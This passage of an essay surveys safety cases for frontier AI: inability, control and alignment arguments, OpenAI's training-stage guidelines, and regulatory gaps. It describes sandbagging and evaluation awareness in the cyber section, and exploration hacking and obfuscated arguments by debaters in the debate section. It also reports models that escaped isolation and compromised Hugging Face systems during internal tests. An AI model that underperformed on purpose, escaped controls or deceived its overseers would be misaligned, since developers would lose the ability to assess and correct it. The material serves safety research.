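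International rules now require cases of this kind. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, run an audited safety management system, and report on performance after deployment. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A parallel technical regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires a documented safety case.

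The drafters also encountered the semantic gap. At a meeting in May 2026, experts considered a proposal to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question until July.

### Four kinds of argument for general-purpose models

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train general-purpose models on simple objectives, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. Unlike a pedestrian detector, these models have no single task, and developers have no full specification of correct behaviour to test them against. Writers of safety cases for these models therefore tend to start with a serious harm and argue that the model will not cause it.

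In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. A trustworthiness, or alignment, argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not try to. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Clymer and colleagues intended this last category for systems much more powerful than those of 2024.

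The arguments are ordered roughly by increasing AI capability. Inability is the simplest claim to test, and developers relied on it for most early models, often without writing the argument down.

### An inability argument for cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template, in CAE notation, for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template first divides attacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers describe risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. They concentrate on the easiest of these attacks, reasoning that a model unable to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones.

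One branch concerns a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developers must show that the model cannot help this person reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". They cannot test this by having volunteers attack real infrastructure, so they use proxy tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a person or model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

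| Step | Claim | Side-claim | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | The chosen risk models include the easiest routes to serious harm | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy task | The model cannot lift a non-expert's score to the apprentice threshold | The tasks and threshold predict success against real targets | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly |
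| Evaluation | The score stayed below the threshold in this test | Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Attackers may have better training data or unpublished tools |

Each step replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a narrower one, so the argument depends largely on the side-claims that justify these replacements. To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how real non-experts and apprentices score without the model. Experiments can measure this, though paid volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation. Evaluators also have to test the model both as an assistant that people use and as an agent with tools, since an agent may complete tasks that a person talking to the model cannot.

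The last side-claim can fail if evaluators use poor prompts or skip fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). It can also fail if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms. Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Fine-tuning offers some protection against it, because training on good solutions tends to bring out hidden ability, but this may not work if the solutions are poor or the model does not generalise from them.

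Developers can't write tests for attacks they haven't imagined, so the template instead supports its claim about novel attacks with three items of evidence: monitoring for new threats, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links these items directly to the claim, with no argument in between.

The missing argument is hard to supply. Monitoring and an emergency plan show that the developer would try to respond, but to conclude that the risk is acceptable, a reader also has to believe that the developer would notice an attack in time and be willing to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list both doubts as defeaters and leave them unanswered. The emergency plan fails if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

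### When an inability argument stops working

The conventional branch holds only while models score below the apprentice threshold. A higher score would leave the claim of inability unsupported, but it would not prove that a model could help someone attack a real power station, since practice systems may be easier to break into.

Good safeguards cannot make the inability claim valid at that point, because the claim has to hold without them. The developer can still argue that the cyber risk is acceptable, but has to base that argument on safeguards, the model's alignment or who has access to the model.

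Models that still score below a threshold raise a different difficulty, because they may recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

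The study showed that models can recognise tests, but not that they score lower on purpose. It does remove one reason for dismissing sandbagging, since a model that could not tell a test from real use would have trouble underperforming only in tests. The possibility of sandbagging casts much more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because a model can deliberately fail to break into a network but cannot succeed without the ability to do so.

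### An alignment argument based on debate

If a model can cause harm, a developer may want to argue that it will not choose to. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need. It is a hypothetical case from the UK AI Security Institute about a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. The main danger is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

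People would struggle to check this work, so the developers train the system through debate. Two AI debaters argue over whether an answer is right, a model that simulates human judgement picks the winner, and training rewards that debater. A complete debate would explore every argument and counterargument, which would take far too many resources, so the debaters follow a single path, as two players do in a game of Go. If both debaters play well, the result should be evidence of who would have won the complete debate. The developers hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy.

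The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising past a somewhat larger fraction, ε.
4. The system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes at an error rate of ε.

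Suppose that ε′ is 0.8% and ε is 1%. Over 1,000 answers, the system would make about eight mistakes at the rate reached in training and about ten at the highest rate allowed in deployment. If mistakes at the 1% rate were independent, the chance of getting all 1,000 answers right would be

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. A 1% error rate is therefore no protection where a single wrong answer could be catastrophic. Whether it is tolerable elsewhere depends on how many bad actions serious sabotage would take. If it took 50 in one run, ten mistakes would not be enough, but if it took five, the fourth claim would fail. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every mistake as deliberate and as harmful as possible. The resets matter for the same reason, since a system that could coordinate across five runs might collect its 50 bad actions ten at a time.

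They call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. This requires ρ × k to be small compared with the total value at stake, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before retraining. If a bad decision could do at most £1,000 of damage and retraining followed every 100 decisions, the system could do at most £100,000 of damage before the next retraining. Buhl and colleagues expect this condition to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that a careful company could meet it with earlier systems and use those systems for safety research.

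Buhl and colleagues also say that current techniques cannot support a strong version of the argument. One gap concerns the first claim. A debater might avoid trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them, which is known as exploration hacking. It could, for example, hold back a good counterargument that it did not want people to learn about. Training would then appear to have converged even though better strategies remained. The sketch requires "exploration guarantees" against this, but nobody yet knows how to provide them. The sketch also leaves the evidence box empty for the claim that exploration hacking is the main danger, because Buhl and colleagues regard that claim as mostly a hunch.

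The second claim needs good human input. Random errors by judges should average out over many debates, but the system would learn to exploit biases that judges share. Trial debates in mathematics could check judges' verdicts against known answers, although good judgement there might not carry over to questions about research strategy. In experiments so far, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not when that gap was small or absent.

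The second claim also requires that debaters cannot succeed with obfuscated arguments. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither side can find with a realistic amount of computation, so a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw. The sketch relies on a new format, prover-estimator debate, to prevent this. One debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to locate the flaw.

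Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the format in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They proved that an honest debater can win with computing effort comparable to its opponent's if the problem is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer. This is progress on obfuscation, but it makes the argument depend on stability, for which the safety case sketch also gave no evidence. If a question is unstable, the format returns no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. The proof applies to well-played debate, so developers would still need evidence that training produces debaters who play that well.

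## Whether the engineering method carries over to frontier AI

People who write safety cases for frontier models usually justify the method by pointing to reactors, oil platforms and aircraft. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York reconstruct this reasoning as an argument from analogy: safety-critical industries use safety cases and have techniques that can transfer to frontier AI, so frontier AI developers should use safety cases too. They add that if no relevant technique transfers, the past use of safety cases is no reason to adopt them for frontier AI.

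The long use of assurance cases shows that regulators trust them, but there is little evidence that they prevent accidents. The argument for using them for frontier AI therefore depends on the claim that the method transfers from engineering. Frontier AI has only some of what engineers can usually count on when they write a case for a reactor: a list of hazards, agreed standards, a fairly stable design, safety work from the start of the project, and a regulator who can refuse a licence.

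*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest early argument for adoption. It cites the industrial record, but two of its reasons don't depend on that record. An explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find holes in a risk assessment. It also leaves developers free to choose the tests and safeguards that suit a particular model, which is useful while methods are changing quickly. The developer has to overcome a presumption that the system is unsafe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues accept that fixed rules are cheaper to follow and easier to enforce.

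The UK AI Security Institute was more cautious in 2024. It argued that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, because those models could not cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. Nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models, so the institute planned safety case sketches. It wanted the sketches to be detailed even where the details were guesses, because readers can find flaws in a specific proposal more easily than in a general one.

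### Hazards and the standards for judging them

The pump's designers could list hazards such as a runaway motor, free flow and a keying mistake. Writers on frontier AI have tended to start by defining how much harm counts as a catastrophe, and their definitions differ. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An accident that killed 5,000 people would clearly count under the first definition but might not under the second.

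Feakins and colleagues ask when goal misspecification, which means training a model towards the wrong objective, becomes a hazard, and whether it must threaten billions of dollars in damage or occur in a superintelligent model that is scheming. Engineers would call it a hazard whatever the size of the harm, and estimate the severity separately. A definition limited to catastrophes leaves out lesser harms, such as the psychological damage a flattering chatbot might do. It may also leave out early signs of a fault that could later cause much greater harm.

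Extreme severity also causes a problem for the common practice of calculating risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, a chance of one in a thousand and a chance of one in a billion both give an infinite risk, and the calculation can no longer show which of two safeguards is better. Feakins and colleagues turn to the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, which requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This helps less than they suggest, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

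Someone therefore has to choose a tolerable probability first. Buhl and colleagues do so in an illustrative case, where the risk becomes unacceptable at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/n rule, showing from experience alone that a system met this limit would take

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years

of operation without such an event. The developer would have to rely on arguments about what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

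Established industries have standards for the second of these. Engineers assign a safeguard a safety integrity level based on a risk assessment, and the level sets how reliable the safeguard must be. At level 2, for example, a safeguard that is rarely needed must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed. Feakins and colleagues see a possible equivalent in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. But each company sets its own levels, and they mainly determine when a model's abilities call for stronger protection. The industry has no agreed figure for how often that protection may fail.

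### A system that keeps changing

A hospital can buy the same model of pump for years, but a frontier model may gain new tools and further training within weeks of its release. In their illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues handle this with a safety margin. The margin allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the original computation (about 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 10²⁶). Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new case. Developers can measure their own computation, but they can only forecast the improvement from prompting and software, and a tool published by someone else could bring a year's expected improvement in a week.

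In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers would revise throughout a model's life with the help of partly automated checks. The idea builds on the safety performance indicators used for self-driving vehicles, and the team demonstrated it on a safety case about cyberattacks. For example, a model might score 25% on a set of practice attacks at release, below a 40% threshold for concern. If a new tool later raised the score to 45%, the system would flag the claim that the model can't carry out such attacks as unsupported, and someone would have to decide what to do. The method's weakness is that its checks would miss any attack nobody has written a test for.

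In 2025, Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to work out how much confidence such a case deserves. They applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument about cyber misuse and looked for ways to assign probabilities to its lowest-level claims. One was a Delphi exercise, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Language models played all the experts. Other researchers can repeat this cheaply, though models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Barrett and colleagues found confidence hard to quantify, but the attempt helped them improve the case. Engineers have also struggled to justify a single confidence figure for a whole argument.

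### Safety work before deployment

York's main complaint is that writers on AI use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, explicitly focus on deployment decisions. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one step. The equivalent decisions for a model might be to change its training so that it learns less about biological weapons, or to hesitate before adopting a new architecture whose reasoning people cannot follow.

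They also object to Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute giving pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) its own safety case. Separate cases could miss how decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, and think the opposite is more plausible, because a powerful model that nobody fully understands needs a careful organisation around it.

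The York group's example is a GSN argument that a frontier system will not have a catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument groups the controls by stage: development, deployment and post-deployment.

The argument for weapons starts from the premise that the training data contain dangerous knowledge and are too large for developers to remove all of it. Developers therefore use human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Because this is imperfect, they add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including any extra flattery that the human feedback has encouraged. Each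 safeguard addresses a specific weakness in the one before, but the example gives no figure for the remaining risk, and a case about only two events cannot support a claim about catastrophes in general.

Habli, a member of that group, had already set out a broader approach with other colleagues in 2025. Their "BIG" (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument places the AI model within a case for the whole system, including the people and organisations around it, and is meant for both narrow and general-purpose AI. A hospital could use it to make a case for one diagnostic assistant on its own wards. The developer of a general-purpose model has a harder task, because its customers hold much of the evidence about each setting where the model is used.

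Events in 2026 strengthened the argument for safety cases that cover more than public release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case limited to public deployment would not have covered those tests.

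OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the method earlier, during training. The company now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

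*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, details the guidelines. The documents must cover alignment training, the isolation of models and live monitoring. A second team member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research. Any of them can veto the run.

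Other safeguards apply during training. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically, though this depends on the monitors raising an alert. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run. This gives the safety case a practical role that the Nimrod's never had, because a flaw in the argument can stop the work.

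OpenAI was still introducing these measures internally when it published them. Constellation Research's news item on the announcement, *OpenAI*, reports that the company was also pausing some of its frontier reinforcement learning to meet its standards for alignment, security and monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release in turn.

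These guidelines address much of York's complaint about timing, but not all of it, because the requirement starts with reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the architecture and most of the training data. A training team could include those earlier choices in its argument, but it would be justifying decisions already made.

### Who can refuse

The operator of a British reactor needs a licence from a regulator. In frontier AI, the power to reject a safety argument lies mostly with the company that wrote it. At OpenAI, the company's own executives hold the vetoes. According to 卜, the guidelines also give internal oversight bodies access to the case and auditors enough access to check it, but reserve the veto for senior leaders. The guidelines make the executive in charge of a run answerable for its safety case, with consequences for that person's performance review. This may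 counteract the pressure to finish on time, though the same company decides what counts as good performance.

Companies' public promises have mostly been about general policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in early 2025, and Buhl and colleagues counted four that had already done so. A framework is a company-wide plan for managing risk, while a safety case covers one system. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to justify the framework too, by explaining why a model below the company's capability thresholds is safe enough. Otherwise a developer could follow its framework and still release a dangerous model because the thresholds were wrong.

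Some frameworks have called for something close to a safety case. In 2024, AISI noted that Google DeepMind's second level of deployment safeguards included a safety case tested by a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind sent its response plans to internal safety councils. These bodies could reject a weak argument, but a company that sets up its own reviewers can change their powers.

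Anthropic came closer to a published safety case in October 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The report considers several ways a model could do serious damage and argues against them on grounds of inability, control and trustworthiness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The report covers only one type of risk, and the model was already in use, so METR's review did not determine whether Anthropic could release it. No developer appears to have published a full safety case for a frontier model.

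In Britain, where the safety case began, no regulator can demand one for a frontier model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The report identifies ten gaps, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds, independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release and powers to halt deployment. Much the same safeguards make safety cases effective in other industries. Among other measures, the committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

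California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. These duties make it easier for outsiders to notice when a developer breaks a promise. The Act does not require developers to prove that a model is acceptably safe, and it does not set up a licensing system that would let an official refuse the model's release.

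OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company's practices align with the Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk assessments apply to models that the company has released externally. They cover internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model will get round human oversight. The September guidelines go further by covering training, but they are the company's own rules.

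### Whether writing a safety case distorts judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He expects that writing them would harm researchers' judgement, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. Leveson made the same objection about engineers. Greenblatt also thinks that if AI advances quickly, companies will be unable to write convincing cases and will probably carry on without them. In that situation, a test designed for a safety case could reassure people if the model passed but would change nothing if it failed. He would prefer researchers to gather evidence of danger that others can understand, and companies to publish reports on the risks they find.

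Joshua Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases led him to consider faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Suppose that a model turns hostile in one conversation in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 test conversations would all miss the fault is

0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90

or about 90%. In ten million real conversations it would appear about 100 times, and a single hostile copy might be enough if it could persuade the others. Clymer concluded that developers may need a variety of AI models whose faults are unlikely to coincide.

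Clymer is describing his own experience and Greenblatt is predicting how other people will behave, and nobody seems to have measured either effect in an AI company. Both could be right, since researchers may think more clearly when they ask what would have to be true for a model to be safe, and less clearly when they have to show that it is safe before a launch date.

Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already consists largely of what he wants, evidence about risk collected throughout development. This describes good practice fairly, but the people collecting the evidence may still want the project to go ahead. OpenAI's written dissent addresses that problem more directly by giving someone the job of finding flaws. Its value will depend on whether dissenters can delay a run without damaging their careers. A record of how often they do so would be better evidence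 than either side has now.

Clymer and Greenblatt have similar views on near-term policy, despite their disagreement about judgement. Like Greenblatt, Clymer favours risk reports for now, because safety cases take more work and would restrict AI development more tightly. He thinks this makes it hard to win support for safety cases in American politics, and he advises people there to avoid the term "safety case".
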